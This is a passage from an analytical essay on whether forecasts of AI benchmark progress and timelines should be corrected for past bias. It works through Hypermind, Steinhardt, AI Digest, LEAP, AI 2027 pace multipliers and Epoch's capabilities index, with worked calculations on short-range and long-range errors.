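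Comments from two readers of *AI Forecasting Two Years In* also raise doubts about this test. One asked whether Hypermind's figures included old forecasts that people had never updated. The other, who had taken part, recalled that an earlier version of Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be. If so, some of the overconfidence in the first round came from the software, and a widening rule learned from it would not suit a platform without that limit.

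### Correcting the same error twice

Hypermind's MATH forecasts show why the large shift did so much damage. In 2021, forecasters expected a score of 21% in June 2023. By July 2022, they had raised their median for that date to 64.1%, an increase of 1.90 in log-odds. They had underestimated the 2022 result by 1.94, so they had already made almost the entire correction themselves.

Applying the shift of 1.94 to the old forecast would have raised it from 21% to 65%, close to the result of 69.6%. Applying it to the new forecast counts the same surprise twice, because anyone forecasting in July 2022 could already see that the best score was 50.3% and that 21% was too low.

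Suppose a group of forecasters has a bias of *b* in one round and removes a fraction *f* of it before the next, leaving a bias of (1 − *f*)*b*. Subtracting the full *b* from the next round's forecasts reduces the squared error only if *b* is less than twice the remaining bias, which means *f* must be below one half. If the forecasters have already removed more than half of the bias themselves, the full correction increases the error.

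Hypermind's forecasters were just past that point, as their average error on MATH and MMLU fell 53%, from +1.19 to +0.56. A shift of 1.19 therefore slightly increased the squared error. Half the shift, 0.60, would have cut the squared error from 0.42 to 0.10. But nobody could have known in July 2022 how much of the bias the forecasters had removed, because measuring it required the 2023 results.

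### Steinhardt's own forecasts

Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023 after a one-hour exercise with his research group. He had previously expected slower progress on MATH than Hypermind's forecasters did, and in his notes for the new forecast he wrote that he had underestimated progress before and "should potentially adjust upwards". He also gave a 12% chance of no significant progress on MATH, which lowered his forecast.

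He combined these considerations by judgement and got a median of 71% for MATH. He then saw that Metaculus' community was at 74% and raised his forecast to 73%. For MMLU, his median was 82%, which he left unchanged because it was similar to the community's. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The MATH forecast, the only one he moved towards the community's, was therefore too high, although the move was small.

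Steinhardt's average error on the two benchmarks was +0.08, so he had little bias left to correct. A shift of +1.94 would have raised his MATH forecast to 95% and his MMLU forecast to 97%. Judged by his actual forecasts, he was no longer too cautious about these benchmarks, though he notes that there were only two.

On MMLU, Steinhardt did better than Hypermind by considering what particular models could do. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%. On the science and mathematics subjects, which made up 19 of the 57, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. Combining the two models' strengths would therefore add (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points, for a score of 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was 72.5%, which Steinhardt called too low at the time, and the result was 86.4%. His argument could have improved the forecast without any estimate of Hypermind's past bias.

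Even the small error in his MATH forecast depended on which systems counted. The paper behind the 69.6% score also described a method that improved performance by about 10 points, but it didn't count because the question's rules didn't allow its training data. If it had counted, the result would have been around 80%, and his forecast of 73% would have been too low instead of too high.

The later results are harder to use. In July 2022, Metaculus' community expected MATH scores of 83% in June 2024 and 88% in June 2025. The question for those dates closed in June 2025 and was due to resolve on 29 August, but it was still unresolved in October 2025. Metaculus resolved a separate question, about the start of 2025, at 94.8%. If both questions count the same models, the community's forecast for June 2025 was too low by at least 0.91 in log-odds.

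The same community's July 2022 median forecast for MATH in June 2023 was slightly too high, with an error of −0.22. A correction based on that error would have lowered its forecast for 2025 from 88% to about 85%, further from the outcome. Whether models may use tools also matters. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH, already above the community's forecast for 2024. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether such a result should count.

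### From MATH to the survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey provides a later test for a correction learned from the 2022 contest. When the survey opened, the answers to the training questions had been public for more than two years. However, the survey's participants and benchmarks were different from the contest's.

The MATH shift of +1.94 would have changed the survey's forecasts as follows:

| Benchmark | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Result |
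|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 98% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 92% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 91% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 82% | 40.7% |

All four corrected forecasts are too high. Their mean squared error is 3.14, more than seven times the original forecasts' 0.42. Even for Cybench, where the respondents had underestimated progress most, the correction barely improves the forecast.

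Adding more training questions makes the correction less harmful. Including the 2022 MMLU error lowers the shift to 1.19, and including Hypermind's 2023 errors on both benchmarks lowers it to 0.88. Using every error from both years, including those on the two vision benchmarks, gives a shift of 0.58 and a mean squared error of 0.44, barely worse than no correction. The survey's average error was +0.27, so a shift had to be below 0.54, twice that error, to help.

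These calculations show how a correction can fail to transfer, but not how often it would. Hypermind's contestants forecast for money in 2021, when few people had tried to solve MATH with a language model. AI Digest's respondents were mostly readers of an AI newsletter who expected rapid progress, and they made their forecasts after three years of surprising results. Their lower bias could reflect any of these differences.

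A survey's past results may be a poor guide to how its respondents should adjust. Epoch AI's reviewer doesn't think forecasters as a whole should change much after overestimating SWE-bench Verified, but adds that individuals with different beliefs might have to. He compared people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so there is no good case for correcting the two groups separately.

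### From the survey to the expert panel

The survey's own average error of +0.27 gives a much smaller correction. The obvious place to apply it is LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, where the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026. Adding 0.27 to the log-odds raises this to 18%, but the result will be at least 33%. The correction removes only about a quarter of the log-odds error.

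The larger shifts that did badly on AI Digest's survey do better here:

| Shift | AI Digest's mean squared error | LEAP's forecast of 14% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 14% |
| +0.27 | 0.35 | 18% |
| +0.58 | 0.45 | 23% |
| +0.88 | 0.72 | 28% |
| +1.19 | 1.20 | 35% |
| +1.94 | 3.14 | 53% |

The +0.27 shift was calculated from AI Digest's four errors, so its score of 0.35 is not a test. The rest of the table shows little agreement between the two rounds. A shift of 1.19 almost triples the squared error in one round and brings it close to the minimum possible in the other. The +1.94 shift from MATH reproduces the 53% that Todd reports for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, but this is a coincidence and not evidence that the same shift applies to AI forecasts in general.

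This also falls short of a proper backtest. LEAP's experts made their forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025, before AI Digest's year-end questions had resolved, so nobody could have calculated the +0.27 correction in time. LiveCodeBench Pro is also a selective example, because its score has already exceeded the forecast.

A correction may not transfer even when the benchmark stays the same. AI Digest's respondents underestimated the FrontierMath result by only 0.03 in log-odds. Applying that correction to Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 would raise it to 33%, but the best score had already reached 94% by September, so his forecast was too low by at least 3.5 in log-odds. Even the much larger MATH correction would have raised it only to 77%.

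### The pace of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a useful contrast because its forecasts overall predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI progress through 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and gave each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted.

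Their overall estimate in February 2026 was about 65%. In July, they added that a preliminary analysis of more data suggested about 75%. Todd, linking to a later update by the AI Futures Project, gives a range of 70% to 90%.

The single figure hides large differences between subjects. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario predicted that companies would reach a value of $500 billion in June, and OpenAI's valuation reached that level in October.

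For METR's time horizon, the multiplier depends on which prediction progress is compared with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the forecasting model behind AI 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory on the published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate of how much AI speeds up software research is also behind schedule, but mainly because they have lowered their estimate for early 2025. Some of the apparent shortfall therefore comes from correcting the starting value rather than from slow progress afterwards.

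The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. When Lifland and Kokotajlo average by category, the overall figures range from 58% to 66%. When they average over individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. These figures can differ because some categories contain more predictions than others. In a hypothetical example, eight predictions about computing hardware have an average pace of 90%, and two about benchmarks have an average of 15%. The mean over all ten is 75%, but the mean of the two category averages is 52.5%.

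Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the average over individual predictions a worse indicator than the average over categories. Averaging by category prevents a subject from dominating just because the scenario contains many closely related predictions about it. But it also gives a category with one or two predictions as much influence as one with many, so a single odd result can change the total substantially.

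The choice has large consequences when people use the multiplier to adjust a forecast. In AI 2027, AI progresses from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The table repeats the calculation for other multipliers, counting from 1 April 2025:

| Multiplier | Source of the figure | Start of the transition | End of the transition |
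|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category-based average | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Overall estimate, February 2026 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean over predictions; also the July 2026 update | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median over predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | Top of the range Todd gives | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The end date moves by 20 months between the lowest and highest multipliers. Lifland and Kokotajlo treat this pace estimate as an addition to their other forecasting methods. They expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this with their own model of AI progress moves the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal median dates for full coding automation are later still, at 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

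The July update allows a rough test of whether the first multiplier still held in the next period. If progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace for the nine months from April to December 2025, and at 75% over the full 15 months to the end of June 2026, then progress in the first half of 2026 covered 15 × 0.75 − 9 × 0.65 = 5.4 months of the scenario in six months, a pace of 90%. Applying the 65% multiplier to those six months would have given a forecast of only 3.9 months of progress. The uncorrected forecast of six months would have been closer.

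This assumes the two estimates measure the same predictions over different periods. If the new data instead changed the figures for 2025, the original multiplier was too low. Either way, someone using the February estimate would have slowed the scenario too much.

A multiplier below 1 also doesn't prove that the people behind the scenario were biased. According to Todd, AI 2027 represented their most likely timeline, and their median one was later. If they thought delays were more likely than even faster progress, they would have expected reality to lag behind the scenario. Applying a correction based on the scenario to their median forecasts would therefore be a mistake, because it would add a delay they had already allowed for.

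### Forecasters who adjust by themselves

A correction rule assumes that forecasters will repeat their past errors, but they can read about those errors and adjust. One participant in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament cited the results of Steinhardt's contest, including a score of 50.3% on MATH against a forecast of 12.7%, as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Applying a correction learned from that contest to this participant's forecast could correct for the same error twice.

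The warning was evidently not enough for the tournament as a whole. Even in the final stage, which ended months after the MATH surprise, superforecasters gave low probabilities to the scores that AI achieved. Some participants may have adjusted by the right amount while others ignored the warning, but a group median doesn't show these differences. A backtest with individual forecasts could check whether participants who mentioned earlier misses had smaller errors than those who didn't.

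People can also learn from one kind of question without applying the lesson to another. Planned Obsolescence observed in 2023 that machine learning researchers seemed to have become better at forecasting MATH and MMLU after the surprises of 2022, yet many still failed to anticipate what ChatGPT and GPT-4 would do. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, for example, expected AI to take years to write a good high school history essay. If forecasters have improved only on familiar benchmarks, applying an earlier correction to their benchmark forecasts could make those forecasts worse, even though their forecasts of other abilities still need correcting.

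Discussion does not always move forecasters in the right direction either. The 2022 tournament asked how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2030. A reader of the tournament's report noted that experts started with much higher forecasts than superforecasters but lowered them after the groups exchanged arguments. The final forecasts were about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence considered these far too low and predicted a run costing over $1 billion by 2025. An analyst who knew only that the groups had debated the question might wrongly assume that the debate had reduced their bias.

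The Metaculus community showed no bias on its series of AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020, so a correction learned from that series would have been about zero. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the community underestimated benchmarks in the next tournament. A correction based on that finding would have raised the community's July 2022 forecast for MATH in 2023, which was already too high.

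Prieto had doubts about applying his finding to later forecasts. Most of the forecasts he analysed resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and he thought the period after felt qualitatively different.

Todd is unusually specific about his own adjustment. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier trend, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, but he had thought of it as more like one from 10% to 12%. The result is nearly the same on the log-odds scale, where the three increases are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20.

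He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. An upward correction based on his August 2025 forecasts might therefore make his later ones too high. There is already reason for caution with revenue, because his median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 is the one he thinks could turn out too high.

### A rule for AI company leaders

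Todd also suggests a correction for predictions by the leaders of AI companies. He writes that over the previous 18 months, assuming that whatever they predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months would have worked "pretty well". As a pace factor, this ranges from 1 (no correction) to one third. AI 2027's multiplier of 65% would turn six months into about nine, which is within that range.

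Todd made the rule after seeing the results, and nobody appears to have tested it on later predictions. The rule doesn't specify which leaders or statements to include, or whether a prediction of two years should become a range of two to six years. Leaders make many vague claims, so a test would need a complete list of dated predictions with clear criteria.

The rule looks safer than it is because successful predictions can count in its favour before others have had time to break the 18-month limit. A six-month prediction made in January 2026 cannot break that limit until July 2027, and most of the six-month predictions from the period Todd reviewed have not yet had time to fail in that way.

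The range also needs a stated probability. Suppose that when leaders say six months, the true median wait is 12 months, the middle of Todd's range of six to 18 months. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution, only 35% of the events would happen within that range, with about 29% happening sooner and 35% later. An analyst who expected the range to contain 80% of outcomes would reject it, even though its centre was right. A forecast for each prediction, such as a 50% chance within 12 months, would be easier to score.

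Even if the rule works for company leaders, it would be a mistake to apply it to expert panels. Leaders were slightly too optimistic, while most of the panels Todd examined were too pessimistic, so slowing a panel's forecast by a factor of up to three would increase the error.

### Whether to correct now

The case for correcting new forecasts is strongest for panels that keep underestimating benchmark progress. The Forecasting Research Institute published its findings about the 2022 tournament in September 2025. Two months later, LEAP's experts still gave a median of 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro. Publishing the findings did not remove the problem, whether or not the panellists had read them. A statistically convincing estimate of the bias could take decades, and leaving forecasts uncorrected until then also risks error.

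A small upward shift would have helped in each of these four sets of benchmark forecasts:

| Forecasts | Benchmarks | Average error | A shift helps if it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, for June 2023 | 2 | +0.56 | 1.13 |
| Steinhardt, for June 2023 | 2 | +0.08 | 0.17 |
| AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | 4 | +0.27 | 0.54 |
| LEAP's experts, for 2026 | 1 | At least +1.11 | At least 2.21 |

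A shift of 0.1, for example, which would raise a forecast of 40% to 42%, would have reduced the squared error in every row and cut AI Digest's by about 10%. But 0.1 was chosen by looking at the table, so this does not count as a successful test. The table also includes only one LEAP question, which was chosen because its forecast was already known to be too low.

The main argument against correcting is now that the right size of correction varies so much. The largest helpful shift is 0.17 for Steinhardt and more than 2 for LEAP's experts, and an analyst has to choose a shift before knowing which of them the next group will resemble. AI 2027 would have needed a correction in the opposite direction on most measures. Its predictions and AI Digest's survey were both too high on SWE-bench Verified, so even benchmark forecasts are not always too low.

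These objections count more against large corrections than small ones. Hypermind's record does not justify adding 1 or 2 to the log-odds of a new forecast, because the people making it can already see the scores that caused the earlier miss. If a panel has a record of underestimation, organisers can defend shifting its benchmark forecasts by around 0.1 as a cautious guess, provided they also publish the original forecasts and register the shift before the next round opens. Checking whether forecasters have the latest scores is probably more useful at first, and organisers can do this for each question without assuming that forecasters will repeat an old mistake.

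## Does a correction tested on short-range questions hold for long-range ones?

A correction that works one year ahead may be far too small or far too large at five years. Most of the benchmark forecasts that can test a correction today looked one or two years ahead, while many of the AI forecasts people care about most are for 2030, 2040 or later. If forecasters misjudge the speed of progress, their error grows with time, and a fixed shift becomes too small. A pace factor, which scales the predicted speed, remains accurate only if forecasters keep misjudging the speed by the same proportion.

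### How the error grows

Suppose a forecaster expects an index to rise by *g* points a year and it actually rises by *r*. After *t* years, the error is (*r* − *g*) × *t*. A shift learned from one-year questions adds *r* − *g* to each forecast, which leaves an error of (*r* − *g*) × (*t* − 1). Multiplying the forecast rise by a pace factor of *r*/*g* removes the whole error over any number of years, as long as neither rate changes.

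The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, gives a realistic example. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the best score over time, using data from December 2021 to December 2025, and found the best-fitting break on 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before the break and 15.5 points per year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

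The table shows what would happen to a forecaster who extended the older rate from April 2024. The figures come from simple arithmetic on the two rates, and the last row assumes the faster rate continues until 2029.

| Years ahead | Forecast gain | Gain at the faster rate | Original error | Error after a shift of 7.1 | Error after a pace factor of 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 15.5 | +7.1 | 0 | 0 |
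| 2 | 16.7 | 30.9 | +14.2 | +7.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 41.7 | 77.3 | +35.6 | +28.5 | 0 |

The pace factor looks perfect here because the example assumes a constant rate of progress. If the faster rate lasted only two years and progress then returned to 8.3 points a year, the five-year gain would be 55.9 points. The original forecast would be 14.2 points too low and the shifted one 7.1 too low, but the pace factor would make the forecast 21.4 points too high.

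Such a slowdown is plausible. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the length of task AI models can complete is growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The pace factor for the AI 2027 scenario also seems to have changed within months.

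Uncertainty about the rate also matters more in longer forecasts. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the faster rate is 13 to 18 points a year, so the range for the total change is 5 points wide after one year and 25 points wide after five.

### What earlier errors would have suggested

Errors from before 2024 would not have revealed the coming underestimate. Suppose a forecaster expected the best score to rise 8.3 points a year when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 scores 126.2 in the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index, so the forecast for a year later would have been 134.5. The best score by then was 126.5, 8.0 points below the forecast. A correction based on that error would have lowered the next forecast just before progress sped up.

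From April 2024, the same method would have produced errors of +8.7 after one year and +14.3 after two. Subtracting 8 points would have nearly doubled the first of these. (Nobody in 2023 could have known the rate of 8.3, since Epoch AI estimated it from later data, but a forecaster who extrapolated only from GPT-4's release to April 2024 would have expected little more than one point a year and missed by even more.)

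Neither simple rule fits both errors. A shift of 8.7 points, learned from the first year, would have left the two-year forecast 5.6 points too low. A pace factor of 2.04, learned from the same year, would have made the two-year forecast 3.1 points too high.

A likely reason is that progress both jumped and sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, brought a one-off improvement followed by a trend two to three times as fast. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their fitted line on the index was 4.7 points above the line for other models. A shift corrects for a jump and a pace factor corrects for a faster trend, but we can't tell how much of each is needed from a single one-year error.

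Even the one-year error depends on the exact date. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score by 2.4 points a week after the first anniversary, and another model raised it by 3.2 points two weeks after the second anniversary. Measuring at the end of April instead would have given errors of +10.6 and +17.0.

### Why short tests can't choose between curves

Epoch AI compared eight curves, including a straight line, an exponential and one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to past data and tested the predictions up to 12 months ahead. On any given measure, several accelerating curves did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

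Testing a correction only on one-year forecasts can't show which curve to use for 2030, because curves that nearly match after one year can be far apart after five. If an index rises by 15 points a year, it gains 75 points in five years. If it starts at that rate but the rate grows by 15% a year, it gains about 108. After one year, the two differ by about one point, well within the normal scatter of new models. For comparison, Epoch AI's straight-line trend for 1 January 2027 is 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

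The choice of scale adds another difficulty, because a misjudgement of the speed of progress that is constant on one scale will usually vary on another. *General capability* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals, so a 15-point gain need not mean the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale.

On a benchmark scored in per cent, the error can even shrink with time. Suppose the best score is 10%, forecasters expect its log-odds to rise by 1 a year, and they actually rise by 1.85:

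| Years ahead | Forecast | Result | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 41% | +18 |
| 2 | 45% | 82% | +37 |
| 3 | 69% | 97% | +28 |
| 5 | 94% | 99.9% | +6 |

The misjudgement of speed is the same in every row, but the ceiling hides most of it by the fifth year. Long-range corrections need to be tested on measures that will still have room to rise, such as revenue, an index or the length of tasks.

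### What the existing evidence says

Prieto checked whether forecasts in Open Philanthropy's tournament scored worse when questions took longer to resolve. He found no relation, with or without adjusting for subject, but he was mostly comparing waits of under a year with waits of about two years. The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, the score could change by up to 0.73 a year in either direction, which is more than the average score of 0.70.

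Even a more precise result wouldn't settle the question, because he measured accuracy and not the direction of errors. Short-range forecasts could miss in both directions while long-range ones were always too low, and their average scores could still be the same. Forecasters can also keep their scores up by widening their distributions, which does not change any bias in the median.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared people rather than questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant, so short-range accuracy doesn't yet help identify whose long-range views to trust. The comparison can't detect a bias that all participants share, because adding the same error to every forecast leaves a correlation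 unchanged. The long-range answers are also unknown, so nobody can calculate a signed error for those forecasts.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the error was larger at short range than at long range. Researchers' forecasts from 2016 looked about right after six and a half years, while those from 2022 were too slow within months. But the surveys were taken at different points in AI progress, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of range.

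Economics has better data. In *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, Dixon (2026) examined forecasts of up to ten years ahead that Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research made between 1992 and 2023. Its forecasts of GDP growth were too high, and the bias was stronger for forecasts further ahead. Its inflation forecasts had no significant bias. Beyond about five years, roughly where the growth bias became significant, simple statistical models predicted growth better than the institute did. Dixon suggests testing a separate correction for each forecast length.

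The same institute made both sets of forecasts, so its record on inflation would have been a poor guide to correcting even its own growth forecasts. AI forecasters may not share this pattern, but correcting each forecast length separately is worth copying if enough questions resolve.

### From benchmarks to general AI, jobs and growth

Long-range AI questions usually cover different subjects from short-range ones. Short-range questions are typically about benchmark scores, while long-range ones are typically about when AI will match people at most work or how it will affect employment.

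Benchmark corrections may be too small for questions about general AI. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks AI can already do to some minimal standard, but argues that it fails for tasks AI can't do at all. He also argues that beyond a few years, neither current abilities nor their current rate of change is a good anchor. His example is a 2016 table of what AI could do, which mentions none of the abilities that stood out in 2025, such as programming, mathematics and image generation. If he is right, forecasters who extrapolate will underestimate distant progress by much more than their benchmark errors suggest.

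Employment and growth depend on how fast organisations adopt AI as well as on what it can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates technical capability, deployment and changes to society. It cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. It adds that different wordings of the same question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, which could easily exceed a modest correction.

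Forecasters might therefore underestimate AI's capabilities and overestimate their effects. Forecasts were indeed too high on several resolved questions about hardware, research papers and public concern. Erdil, however, expects forecasters to underestimate AI's effect on growth. He criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 0.7% to output over ten years, because it counts only tasks that today's kind of AI could affect. No resolved question shows which view is right.

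LEAP's employment forecast shows how a correction could fail on long-range questions. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. If the whole 4.8-point gap reflects AI, multiplying it by 1.85, the speed-up in the capabilities index, would change the forecast from 2% growth to a 2% fall, even though the correction isn't based on any resolved questions about jobs.

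### Asking the same question at several distances

Nested questions would directly test whether a short-range correction holds for long-range questions. The same people forecast the same quantity on the same day for one, three and five years ahead, so differences in subject, panel and information can't explain differences in the errors. Metaculus used a similar design outside AI in 2022, when it asked for forecasts of various global statistics in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122.

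The pattern of errors would show which rule to use. If the errors stayed constant, at +7, +7 and +7 index points, they would suggest a one-off jump, and a shift would be the better correction. If they grew, from +7 to +21 to +36, they would suggest a steady misjudgement of speed, and a pace factor would be better.

Comparing the errors of one-year and five-year forecasts made at the same time counts the first year twice. The five-year result includes the first year's surprise, so the errors will be related even if forecasters judge the remaining four years perfectly. It is fairer to fit the rule to one-year forecasts that have already resolved, then test it on new five-year forecasts. This requires many years of results, because five-year forecasts made a year apart cover four of the same years. Ten years of results contain only two five-year periods that don't overlap.

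LEAP already has one nearly nested pair of questions. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year, and when it would reach eight hours. The doubling times below follow from the groups' median answers and the starting horizon of 1.5 hours. The ranges allow for any date within the forecast year.

| Group | End of 2026 | Implied doubling time until then | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
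|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 85 to 93 months |

All three groups' answers imply a slowdown after 2026, and the experts' imply that doubling will take at least four times as long. This comparison is rough because the two medians may come from different people. Still, an accurate forecast for 2026 would be weak evidence that the forecast for eight hours is accurate too. If the horizon instead kept doubling every seven months from 3.4 hours, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. Reaching eight hours early would show that the experts' median date was too late, but it would take years to confirm a late date.

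### Which resolutions could serve as tests

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue LEAP's monthly surveys through 2028. The questions about the end of 2026 will provide short-range errors from January 2027. Many other LEAP questions are about 2030, including the share of work hours assisted by AI, AI's use of electricity and white-collar employment. Once the 2030 questions resolve, an analyst could check whether a rule learned from the 2026 answers improves any 2030 forecasts that panellists made roughly two to four years ahead, after the 2026 answers were known. The analyst could also check whether the rule works outside benchmarks.

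The 2022 tournament's next questions also resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. Their topics include US spending on computer research and development, labour force participation in wealthy countries, and the share of US GDP from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "no" would provide almost no evidence about a correction, because a shift of +1 in log-odds would raise the superforecasters' 1% only to 2.7% and worsen the Brier score by less than 0.001.

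The tournament's clearest nested pairs are about climate technology. Participants forecast the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air for both 2024 and 2030. They were too optimistic about both for 2024, so in 2030 an analyst can check whether the error grew, shrank or stayed the same. The result wouldn't necessarily apply to AI, but it would be a rare test of whether one group's short-range bias persists over eight years.

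Revisions to forecasts about 2040 and later can give some evidence of bias before the questions resolve. If forecasts are unbiased, revisions to them should average zero. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. A long run of upward revisions would suggest that the earlier forecasts were too low, but one revision isn't enough evidence of that. Everyone on the panel saw the same nine months of news, and the newer forecasts could turn out to be the wrong ones.
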